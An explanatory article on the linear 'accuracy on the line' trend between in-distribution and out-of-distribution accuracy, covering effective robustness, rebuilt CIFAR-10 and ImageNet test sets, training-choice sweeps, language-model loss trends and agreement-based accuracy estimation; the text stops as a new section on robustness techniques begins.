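# Accuracy on the Line: Do Training Choices Ever Buy Effective Robustness?

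## Accuracy under distribution shift and how effective robustness is measured

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Its developers train it on labelled pictures, then measure its accuracy (the share of pictures it labels correctly) on a test set of other pictures from the same source. Pictures in actual use come from elsewhere, and the classifier is usually less accurate on them. Researchers call this change in the data a distribution shift. A model is robust to the extent that it stays accurate under such a shift.

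Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups took large collections of models trained on the same data and plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on the original test set. For many shifts, the points fell close to a single line. Changing the network design, changing the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training) or training for longer moved a model along that line but seldom off it. Perhaps no training choice, short of changing the data, improves robustness more than the accompanying gain in ordinary accuracy would predict. Testing this requires a way to separate robustness gains from the effect of higher ordinary accuracy.

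### Two accuracies and two kinds of shift

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the task's training set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on a test set for the same task from a different source.

Distribution shifts can be natural or synthetic. In a natural shift, the new pictures are real and unmodified but were collected differently. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) studies one such shift, among other cases, with iWildCam-WILDS, a task in which a model names the animal species in photographs from automatic camera traps. The OOD photographs come from traps that contributed nothing to the training set, and traps differ considerably in angle, lighting and background. A synthetic shift alters existing test pictures. CIFAR-10-C, for example, adds artificial fog, noise or blur to the test set of CIFAR-10, a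 benchmark of small pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Synthetic shifts are easy to make, and their makers can specify them exactly. Nobody can specify exactly what changes from one camera trap to the next, but classifiers in use have to handle changes of that sort.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The line first appeared in research on whether models had overfit to popular test sets. For about ten years, researchers had tuned their models against the same few test sets, mainly those of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. Reported accuracies might have partly reflected quirks of those particular images.

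In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set by repeating the process used to make the original. The creators of CIFAR-10 had drawn its pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million web pictures labeled with some 75,000 keywords, and had paid students to pick out the correct ones. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its keyword, kept the 25 most common keywords for each class (more than 95% of the dataset) and drew new pictures in the same proportions. The proportions matter because they aren't always what one would expect; the most common airplane keyword, for example, is "stealth bomber". One author took the student's role and selected about 9,000 candidates, and another took the supervising researcher's role and removed the doubtful ones. The team also removed near-duplicates of existing CIFAR-10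 pictures, and ran no classifier on the set until it was finished. The new set has about 2,000 pictures, and later papers call it CIFAR-10.1.

A year later, the same group did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). They took candidate pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied the original pictures, and considered only uploads from a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw grids of 48 candidates with a class definition and selected the pictures that belonged to the class. At least ten workers judged each picture. The resulting dataset, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures, ten per class.

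Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Some of Recht and colleagues' results follow, for models ranging from methods that predate deep learning to the best of 2018.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Rank, original | Rank, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
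| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the new test set was roughly $1.69 \cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7\%$, where $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}}$ is accuracy on the original test set. On ImageNet it was roughly $1.11 \cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$. For ResNet-110, the CIFAR-10 formula gives 85.3%, and the measured accuracy was 85.2%.

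These slopes count against the original worry. If a decade of tuning had fitted models to the old test pictures, the newest and most heavily tuned models should have lost the most accuracy on fresh ones, but they lost the least. As Recht and colleagues point out, this test would miss a penalty from reuse that was the same size for every model. Other explanations also failed to account for the drop. Sampling error on 10,000 pictures is about one point either way. On CIFAR-10, re-tuning one network's hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) raised its accuracy on the new pictures only from 85.3% to 85.8%. About 8% of the old CIFAR-10 test pictures were near-duplicates that the team's stricter filter would have removed, but those could explain at most one point of the drop.

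So the new pictures must differ from the old ones in a way that is hard to see. When the team trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 test pictures from new ones, the best network was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

For ImageNet, the workers' behaviour gave a better clue to the drop. Recht and colleagues computed each picture's selection frequency, the fraction of workers who had picked it for its class, and assembled three test sets from one pool of candidates. Accuracy averaged 11.8 points below the original test set when the average selection frequency was 0.73, 3.2 points below at 0.85, and 2.1 points above at 0.93. All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr pictures, and in all three the models fell close to a line. How readily human checkers agree on the pictures thus changed accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the spread among nearly all the convolutional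 networks in the study. But selection frequency does not fully explain the drop. The 0.73 set is the standard ImageNetV2, the one with the 11-to-14-point losses, and the original test set averaged 0.71 in the same experiment, so by this measure ImageNetV2 should have been very slightly easier.

### People on the old and new test sets

If the rebuilt sets were harder or badly labelled, people should do worse on them too. For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues asked nine graduate students to label the roughly 5% of pictures in each set that models got wrong most often (500 old and 115 new), without telling them which set a picture came from. Four students did better on the old pictures and five on the new, and the average score was 0.8 points higher on the new ones. The team called this a preliminary study, which seems right given that it used only nine people and 115 new pictures.

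Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and had each of them label 2,000 pictures, half from the original set and half from ImageNetV2, in shuffled order. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a laptop and a mouse on it, but the benchmark accepts only one answer. Shankar and colleagues therefore counted an answer as correct if it matched any valid label, a score they call multi-label accuracy. On this score, each person's results on the two sets were within one point of each other, while every model they tested still scored 5 to 8 points lower on ImageNetV2.

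All five labelers co-wrote the paper, and three of them had reviewed the test pictures months earlier while compiling the list of valid labels. The other two had never seen the pictures, and their accuracy gaps between the two sets were 0.9 and 0.7 points, so memory is unlikely to explain the small gaps. Five highly motivated experts are a narrow sample of people, but their results show that a classifier can score nearly as well on one set as on the other.

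Scoring with multiple labels instead of one also roughly halves the models' drop in accuracy, and there is some dispute about how much of the rest is real. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, a 2024 paper on relabelling ImageNetV2, puts two labels on 23.85% of the pictures and more than two on another 24.03%. That is far more than Shankar and colleagues, who found several valid labels on about 20% of the pictures they annotated from the two sets. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial portion of the ImageNetV2 drop to such pictures, which are more common there than in the original set, and concludes that models predict well once the scoring allows for them. The size of the drop therefore depends on labelling decisions. These decisions affect the comparison between models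 less, since a test set that is harder or messier for every model lowers the whole line, and robustness in the sense defined below is a model's distance from that line.

### The probit scale and the trend line

A straight line fitted to raw accuracy percentages cannot be right over the whole range. The CIFAR-10 formula above gives about zero for a model with 43% accuracy, although random guessing among ten classes gets 10%. Recht and colleagues got better fits by applying the probit transform to both axes, and Miller and colleagues adopted the same scale.

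The probit of an accuracy $a$ is $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, with a fraction $a$ of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Equal steps on this scale cover fewer percentage points as accuracy nears 100%, which fits the experience that the last few points are the hardest to gain.

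On the probit scale the trend line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = u \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + v,$$

with a slope $u$ and an offset $v$ that one estimates separately for each pair of ID and OOD test sets. Turned back into ordinary accuracies, the line becomes a baseline function:

$$\beta(x) = \Phi\left(u \cdot \Phi^{-1}(x) + v\right).$$

$\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy expected of an ordinary model with ID accuracy $x$. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, $\beta(x)$ is within one percentage point of the actual OOD accuracy of any model trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard method of minimizing average loss on the training set.

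Which models go into the fit is a real choice. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, who proposed the baseline, had 204 ImageNet models to hand and used only the 78 "standard" ones, trained on the usual ImageNet training set with no technique aimed at robustness. Had they included the others, any technique that worked would have pulled the line towards itself and hidden part of its own effect. (They used the closely related logit scale, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, where later work mostly uses the probit.)

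### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues motivate their measure with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model has higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points to the shift where the first loses 5. Its one-point lead comes from being a better classifier in general, so ID accuracy confounds the comparison of robustness.

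Their answer is to subtract what the baseline already accounts for. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)),$$

its vertical distance from the trend line in percentage points. A model on the line has $\rho = 0$.

This number alone can flatter a bad idea. A technique might damage a model on both test sets but damage it somewhat less on the shifted one, and the result would sit above the line while being worse at everything. So Taori and colleagues add relative robustness. If $f'$ is the model $f$ with a technique applied, then

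$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f).$$

Relative robustness has the opposite weakness, because anything that improves accuracy in general usually raises $\tau$ too. Taori and colleagues say a useful technique should have positive effective and relative robustness.

### A worked example, and a way to fool the measure

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the trend line for a ten-class task has a slope of 0.9 and an offset of −0.3 on the probit scale. Model A has 90% ID accuracy. The probit of 0.90 is 1.282, so the line gives $0.9 \times 1.282 - 0.3 = 0.853$, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of $\Phi(0.853)$, or 80.3%. Suppose A has exactly this OOD accuracy. The other three models are attempts to improve on A, and $\tau$ compares each of them with A.

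| Invented model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy predicted by the line | OOD accuracy measured | $\rho$ (points) | $\tau$ against A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: baseline | 90% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 0 | – |
| B: larger network | 94% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 0 | +6.1 |
| C: robustness technique | 90% | 80.3% | 83.0% | +2.7 | +2.7 |
| D: A with half its answers random | 50% | 38.2% | 45.2% | +7.0 | −35.1 |

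Model B gains six points under the shift but has no effective robustness, because a model with 94% ID accuracy is already expected to score 86.4% OOD. A paper that reported only the six points could easily make B look robust. Comparing the raw drops from ID to OOD accuracy would mislead in the same way, since B loses 7.6 points and A loses 9.7. Model C gains less than half as much as B, but it is the only one of the three with a gain that higher ID accuracy cannot explain.

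For each image, model D gives model A's answer with probability one half and otherwise picks one of the ten classes at random. Its ID accuracy is therefore half of 90% plus half of 10%, or 50%, and its OOD accuracy is half of 80.3% plus half of 10%, or 45.2%. The line predicts only 38.2% OOD accuracy at 50% ID, so D is seven points above it and has well over twice the effective robustness of C. Yet D is just a degraded version of A, as $\tau$ shows.

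The construction comes from Miller and colleagues, who use it to show that one can always build models that fall off a probit trend. Changing the coin's odds changes the mixture of A and a pure guesser, and the resulting accuracies trace a straight line on plain percentage axes. The probit trend is a curve on those axes, and in this example it runs below the straight line. Even the pure guesser has $\rho = +2.7$ here, because it gets 10% on both test sets while the trend predicts 7.3% under shift. To one decimal, that equals the real improvement in C.

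A technique that greatly lowers ID accuracy can gain effective robustness partly in the same way a guesser does, which is a reason to distrust a large $\rho$ on a weak model. Miller and colleagues recommend that papers report ID and OOD accuracy together and plot new models against existing ones. This is most useful when there is no baseline for computing $\tau$, as with a model pretrained on other data that has no version without the pretraining. Small values of $\rho$ also call for caution. CIFAR-10.1 has 2,000 images, so the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 90% runs from 88.6% to 91.3%, and an effective robustness of one percentage point for a single model could be sampling noise.

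## The linear trend across architectures, hyperparameters and training length

A trend line works as a baseline only if it holds for many kinds of model and shift. By 2020, most of the evidence came from rebuilt test sets and convolutional networks, then the usual design for image recognition. In 2021, Miller and colleagues published a much wider survey, covering more than 3,000 trained models and about 100,000 evaluations.

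### The models, the shifts and the fits

The models for each task shared little beyond their training data. The CIFAR-10 networks came from thirteen families, some designed by hand and some by automated search, and the wider collection included vision transformers. It also included classical methods that worked directly on the pixels, such as nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training pictures), random forests (which take a vote among many decision trees), support vector machines and logistic regression.

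CIFAR-10 accounts for 1,895 of the models, the FMoW satellite task for 592, the Camelyon17 tissue task for 461 and iWildCam for 197. Evaluations far outnumber models because the team tested most models on several test sets, and often tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Nearly 40,000 of the evaluations are on the artificially corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C.

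Among the test sets not yet described, CIFAR-10.2 is a second re-creation of CIFAR-10, with different annotators. CINIC-10 and STL-10 have the same or nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10 but take their images from ImageNet. In FMoW-WILDS, a model assigns one of 62 types of land or building use to a satellite image. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018, and the OOD score is accuracy in the worst of five world regions, usually Africa. In YCB-Objects, the model estimates the position and rotation of an object in a computer-rendered scene instead of classifying it, and the shift consists of new background textures.

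The $R^2$ of a fit is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, with both accuracies on the probit scale. A value of 1 would mean that every model lies exactly on the line.

| Training data | OOD test set | $R^2$ | Models in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
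| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW-WILDS | later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects | new textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

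Nearest neighbours and a modern ResNet are very different algorithms, yet they fall on the same line on CIFAR-10.2. The probit scale improves the linear fit, but the trend does not depend on it, since the fits for ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2 still reach 0.98 on plain percentage axes.

iWildCam is the weak entry. Its score is macro F1, an average of per-species scores, and many of the species have ten or fewer test pictures, so the error bars are wide. The team dropped test frames with doubtful labels, which raised $R^2$ by only 0.01 or 0.02. Among models trained from scratch, the line accounts for about half of the variation. Miller and colleagues still count iWildCam among the shifts with a linear trend, which seems generous for that group. Networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different and tighter line there.

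### Three sweeps over training choices

The most direct evidence on training choices comes from three sweeps in which Miller and colleagues varied one aspect of training within a few model families and compared the results with the line they had already fitted. In the hyperparameter sweep, they varied model size, regularization (penalties that keep a model's parameters small) and optimizer settings. In the duration sweep, they evaluated every ResNet after each epoch (a full pass through the training data) for 350 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 70 on FMoW. In the data sweep, they trained on random subsets. According to the main text, the CIFAR-10 subsets ranged from 1% to 80% of the training set, but the smallest subset in the appendix has 1,000 of the 50,000 images, or 2%.

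The table gives the hyperparameter ranges, along with those of the main iWildCam experiment. Momentum is the fraction of the previous step that the optimizer carries into the next one, and weight decay steadily pulls the parameters towards zero.

| Task | Model | Settings varied |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ridge regression on pixels | penalty from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{10}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | penalty from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{6}$; 1 to 16,384 features |
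| FMoW | Random forest | depth 1 to 20; 10 to 200 trees; two rules for splitting |
| FMoW | Random features | penalty from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{6}$; 1 to 256 features |
| CIFAR-10 and FMoW | ResNet | 18, 34, 50 or 101 layers; learning rate $10^{-5}$ to 10; momentum 0.33 to 0.99; weight decay $10^{-5}$ to $10^{5}$ |
| iWildCam | Ten network architectures | learning rate $3 \cdot 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$; weight decay 0, $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-2}$ |

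In all three sweeps the models stayed on the line, with an $R^2$ of about 0.99 on CIFAR-10.2. The result was the same on CINIC-10 and on the fog images. On FMoW the $R^2$ was above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for the worst region. The sweeps include settings that nobody would use on purpose. A learning rate that is far too high, for example, lowers a network's ID accuracy, and its OOD accuracy falls by about as much as the line predicts.

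It is not obvious why networks should stay on the line between the start and end of training. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a line to neural networks from the same collection and got a slope of 0.842 and an offset of −0.216 for CIFAR-10.1. That line predicts 9.8% OOD accuracy for a model with 10% ID accuracy, and 80.6% for a fully trained network with 90%. An untrained network guesses and gets about 10% on both test sets, so it starts on the line almost by necessity. If a half-trained network behaved like a fully trained one that guesses on half the pictures, it would sit about four points above the line, but real checkpoints don't do this.

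The sweeps are limited evidence that the choice of optimizer doesn't matter, because they vary an optimizer's settings (learning rate, momentum and weight decay) rather than replace one optimizer with another. Miller and colleagues trained their FMoW and iWildCam networks with Adam, leaving its remaining settings at their defaults, and their pose networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which uses one learning rate for all parameters. They describe no experiment that trains the same network on the same task with both. FMoW may contain an accidental comparison, because Adam was the default there but the swept ResNets have a momentum range, which suggests SGD. If so, models trained with the two optimizers fall on the same line for that task, but the paper does not name the optimizer for those ResNets. The sweeps also omit batch size, learning-rate schedules and data augmentation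 (random alteration of the training images).

One swept setting did make a difference: among iWildCam networks that started from ImageNet pretraining, those with non-zero weight decay followed another line.

### Camelyon17 and other shifts without a clean line

In Camelyon17-WILDS, a model decides whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumour tissue. The 302,436 training patches come from 30 slides at three hospitals. The 85,054 OOD patches come from ten slides at another hospital, where staff stained and scanned the tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found no clear trend between ID and OOD accuracy. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, equivalent to random guessing on this two-class task, to 95%. Random variation between training runs does not explain this spread, because $R^2$ only changed from 0.40 to 0.39 when the team trained every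 model ten times and averaged the results.

Training choices that had no effect on CIFAR-10 made a large difference on this task. Stopping each run according to its accuracy on ID validation data raised $R^2$ for the averaged models to 0.77, while using a separate OOD validation set gave only 0.46. Color-jitter augmentation, which randomly alters colours to imitate the staining differences between hospitals, considerably raised average OOD accuracy and brought $R^2$ to 0.77 for single runs and 0.95 for averages. It requires knowing how the hospitals differ, which makes it a less general remedy. All the augmented models also had fairly high ID accuracy, so the tight trend might not extend to weaker ones. Pretraining on ImageNet left almost no correlation ($R^2$ of 0.05, or 0.14 after averaging).

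Effective robustness is undefined on Camelyon17 because there is no linear trend to measure it from, and a practitioner can't pick a model for a new hospital by its ID accuracy. It remains unclear whether the scatter reflects real differences between models or mostly the test set. Patches from the same slide look alike, so 85,054 patches from ten slides may carry far less information than a test set of that size normally would. Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, airplanes against cats. They took $k$ pictures per class and added altered copies to make a test set of 10,000. The linear fit had an $R^2$ as low as 0.66 for $k$ of 1 or 2, and up to 0.94 for larger $k$. Doing the same to the training set did much less harm, with an $R^2$ of 0.89 for two original pictures per class. Repetitive test data is therefore a plausible cause on Camelyon17, although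 the team did not show that it is the actual one.

Near-duplicate pictures also obscured the linear trend in the first release of iWildCam. Camera traps take pictures in bursts, and that release split them at random between the training set and the ID test set, so the ID test set contained near-copies of training pictures. The fine-tuned networks all had high ID scores but widely differing OOD scores, so they formed a nearly vertical strip. The second release splits the pictures by date, and the trend appears. In both releases, the OOD pictures come from unseen cameras. A linear trend can therefore appear or disappear depending on how carefully the benchmark's makers separated the ID test set from the training data.

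The remaining exceptions are smaller. Some CIFAR-10-C corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, show little or no trend, though the trend looks more linear for every corruption on ImageNet. The line defined by Taori and colleagues' standard ImageNet networks also passes near very weak classical models on four of the OOD sets, including ImageNetV2. It misses them on ObjectNet (objects in unusual scenes and poses), YTBB-Anchors (video frames) and ImageNet-A, which contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

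### The conjecture, and how far a survey can support it

Miller and colleagues turned the pattern into a formal statement. A pair of distributions and a family of models have the $\alpha$-approximate correlation property under a function $\gamma$ if every model $f$ in the family satisfies

$$\left|\gamma(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)\right| \leq \alpha.$$

In their conjecture about ERM models, $\gamma$ is the baseline $\beta$ and $\alpha$ is one percentage point. They state it for CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2 and FMoW. They also suspect that a stronger version holds for all "useful" models trained only on ID data, but they found no satisfactory definition of "useful" that excludes tricks like mixing in random guesses.

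The ERM version of the conjecture covers every architecture, optimizer and stopping point. If two ERM models have the same ID accuracy, their OOD accuracies must each be within one point of the same predicted value, so they can differ by at most two points. A single pair with a larger gap would refute the conjecture for that shift, but measuring the gap well enough takes a larger test set than CIFAR-10.1.

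The fits do not test the conjecture at that precision. As an invented example, suppose the OOD accuracies of a group of models have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the probit scale. With an $R^2$ of 0.99, the residuals around the line have a standard deviation of 0.06, or about 1.7 percentage points at 80% accuracy. If a new optimizer gave half of these models one extra point of OOD accuracy with no change in ID accuracy, the $R^2$ of a single line fitted to all of them would fall by less than 0.001. Nobody would notice the effect in a scatter plot that runs from 10% to 95%, even though a one-point gain would be worth having.

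The 100,000 evaluations are also far from independent, because many come from successive checkpoints of the same network and all the models are evaluated on the same few test sets. Model families also differ in training recipe, so the variation between models could easily hide a small effect of any one training choice.

The survey rules out large effects of the settings it swept. Models trained with learning rates spanning six orders of magnitude, on training sets varying fortyfold in size, and tested at every stage of training all fell near one line on CIFAR-10, and a choice that added ten points of effective robustness would have been obvious. Miller and colleagues call their results evidence for the conjecture and "not ultimate proof". Finding a gain of a point or two requires holding everything else fixed, changing one choice, and repeating the training enough times to separate the effect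 from chance.

### Language models

Researchers found a similar pattern in reading comprehension before the 2021 survey. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), which shares two authors with the survey, introduced new test sets for SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model answers questions about a passage. Scores on the new sets rose almost linearly with scores on the original. Awadalla and colleagues (2022) compared networks that only encode text, only generate it, or do both. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Awadalla's group found the type of architecture made no difference to the trend between accuracies after fine-tuning.

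*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) corrects for this relation when testing whether a model that does well on one OOD test set also does well on another. It uses models trained on MNLI and SNLI, two benchmarks for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models with better in-domain performance tend to do better out of domain too, so the analysis removes the part of each OOD score that in-domain performance predicts, then correlates what is left. The leftover part closely resembles effective robustness.

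For the pretraining of language models, the evidence mostly concerns loss instead of accuracy. Loss is a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the text that actually comes next, so lower is better. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints and a design closer to an experiment than a survey. They started from a base model, changed one ingredient, trained again from scratch, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve or formed a new one. Language models have no natural pair of ID and OOD test sets, so they plotted loss on general web text against loss on tasks such as the MMLU exam questions, counting only the loss on the correct answer. The points follow a shifted power law,

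$$L_y \approx K \cdot (L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y,$$

where $L_x$ and $L_y$ are the two losses, $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that the training data allow, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. With the minimum losses subtracted and both axes logarithmic, this is a straight line with slope $\kappa$.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a state-space model with a very different internal design, hardly moved it, and neither did changing the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units). Model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or no effect. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, the law held even for Mamba models that never exceeded chance accuracy. Some published models deviated from the curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who suspect that the cause is weight tying (using one set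 of parameters both to read tokens and to predict them) but have not tested this. If they are right, at least one architectural detail shifts the curve.

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) varied batch size, which the 2021 image sweeps left out. They trained 108 models of 4 to 75 million parameters on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, with batch sizes from 32 to 512, three values of weight decay, and learning rates multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 100. Loss on held-out Pile text had a near-linear relation to loss on a separate set of programming-language text. The trend is a side observation in a study mainly about the geometry of the models' weights, and the models are tiny by current standards. When Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Python code, the loss before fine-tuning did not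 reliably predict the loss afterwards. This does not contradict Awadalla and colleagues, who compared two test scores of the same fine-tuned model rather than a model before and after fine-tuning.

A straight line in losses does not guarantee one in accuracies. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compares accuracy with perplexity, a standard transformation of the loss, across the checkpoints of one model. On ID data, loss and performance had a correlation of −0.94. On OOD data, the checkpoint with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities, because the model had become more confident. Suppose two models each answer 10 of 100 questions wrong, and on those questions one gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the other gives it 0.01%. Their accuracies are identical, but the wrong answers add 0.23 to the first model's average loss and 0.92 to the second's.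 The language results therefore support the image finding only loosely, because they show a related trend in loss, which can diverge from accuracy on OOD data.

### Agreement between pairs of networks

Checking for a trend line normally requires labels for the OOD data, which are expensive. Baek and colleagues instead measured the agreement between pairs of neural networks, which requires no labels. Agreement is the share of inputs on which both networks give the same answer, right or wrong. When they plotted OOD agreement against ID agreement on the probit scale, the pairs fell on a line wherever the accuracies did, and the two lines had almost the same slope and offset.

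| OOD test set | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Offset, accuracy | Offset, agreement | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | −0.228 | −0.239 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
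| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | −0.289 | −0.266 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

Both relations are weak on iWildCam and Camelyon17. Baek and colleagues classify iWildCam as a shift without a linear trend, whereas the 2021 survey did not. Of the six shifts with a strong trend, only CIFAR-10.2 showed a statistically detectable difference between the two slopes.

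The networks come from the 2021 testbed, except for ImageNetV2, where Baek and colleagues used 50 models from a public library, so the accuracy columns partly repeat the earlier fits. The agreement columns add new information, because two networks with the same accuracy could make entirely different mistakes, and the accuracy trend doesn't determine how often they agree under shift. The match between the accuracy and agreement slopes seems peculiar to neural networks. Random forests, nearest neighbours and linear models fall on the same accuracy line as the networks, but pairs of them follow agreement lines with different slopes and offsets. Neural networks of different architectures apparently have something in common in how their predictions change under shift, which may partly explain why changing the architecture so seldom moves a network off the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues do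 not identify the cause.

The practical use is to estimate OOD accuracy without labels. One fits the line to the agreements and then applies it to each model's ID accuracy. A refined version also uses the model's own OOD agreements. Write $p$ for a probit-transformed accuracy or agreement and $a$ for the slope. If accuracy and agreement share a line, the offset cancels, and any two models $h$ and $h'$ satisfy

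$$\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(h) + p_{\text{OOD}}(h')}{2} = p_{\text{OOD}}(h,h') + a\left(\frac{p_{\text{ID}}(h) + p_{\text{ID}}(h')}{2} - p_{\text{ID}}(h,h')\right).$$

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured without OOD labels, and with at least three models the equations determine each model's OOD accuracy. The refined method's average error was 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.9 on CIFAR-10.2, but 5.5 on Camelyon17. Checkpoints from one training run can replace separately trained models. Using checkpoints from a single ResNet on each task, the error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2, so both relations hold during training as well as between finished networks.

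In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) later compared the agreement method with nine other label-free predictors, using 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD test sets. They scored each predictor by rank correlation, which is 1 if it orders the models correctly by OOD accuracy and −1 if it reverses the order. By their threshold of 0.7, the agreement method was effective on 20 of the 29 sets, more than any other predictor. Its correlation was 0.996 on ImageNetV2, 0.991 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.859 on FMoW and 0.850 on CIFAR-10.1.

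The method failed on most of the shifts that had already looked irregular, with rank correlations of 0.508 on iWildCam and −0.637 on Camelyon17, where it tended to rank the worse models higher. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their Camelyon17 models from ImageNet weights, and the 2021 survey had found almost no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy for models trained that way. The method also did poorly on all three datasets that test on a subgroup in which a spurious correlation breaks, meaning that a feature that predicts the label in training no longer does so under the shift. In CelebA, for example, most blond people in the training photographs are women and the test group is blond men, and the rank correlation was 0.162. A rank correlation is a looser test than a fitted line because it does not measure the size of the gaps between models. Models can therefore differ by a few points in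 effective robustness even on shifts where the method scores high, while low scores mark shifts on which the ordering itself is unreliable.

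## Techniques meant to improve robustness, measured against the trend

People choose learning rates and network sizes mostly for ordinary accuracy, but researchers have also designed many techniques specifically for robustness. The usual evidence for a new one is higher accuracy on a shifted test set. The trend line may predict some or all of that gain from higher ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues subtracted the predicted gain for the techniques available in 2020.

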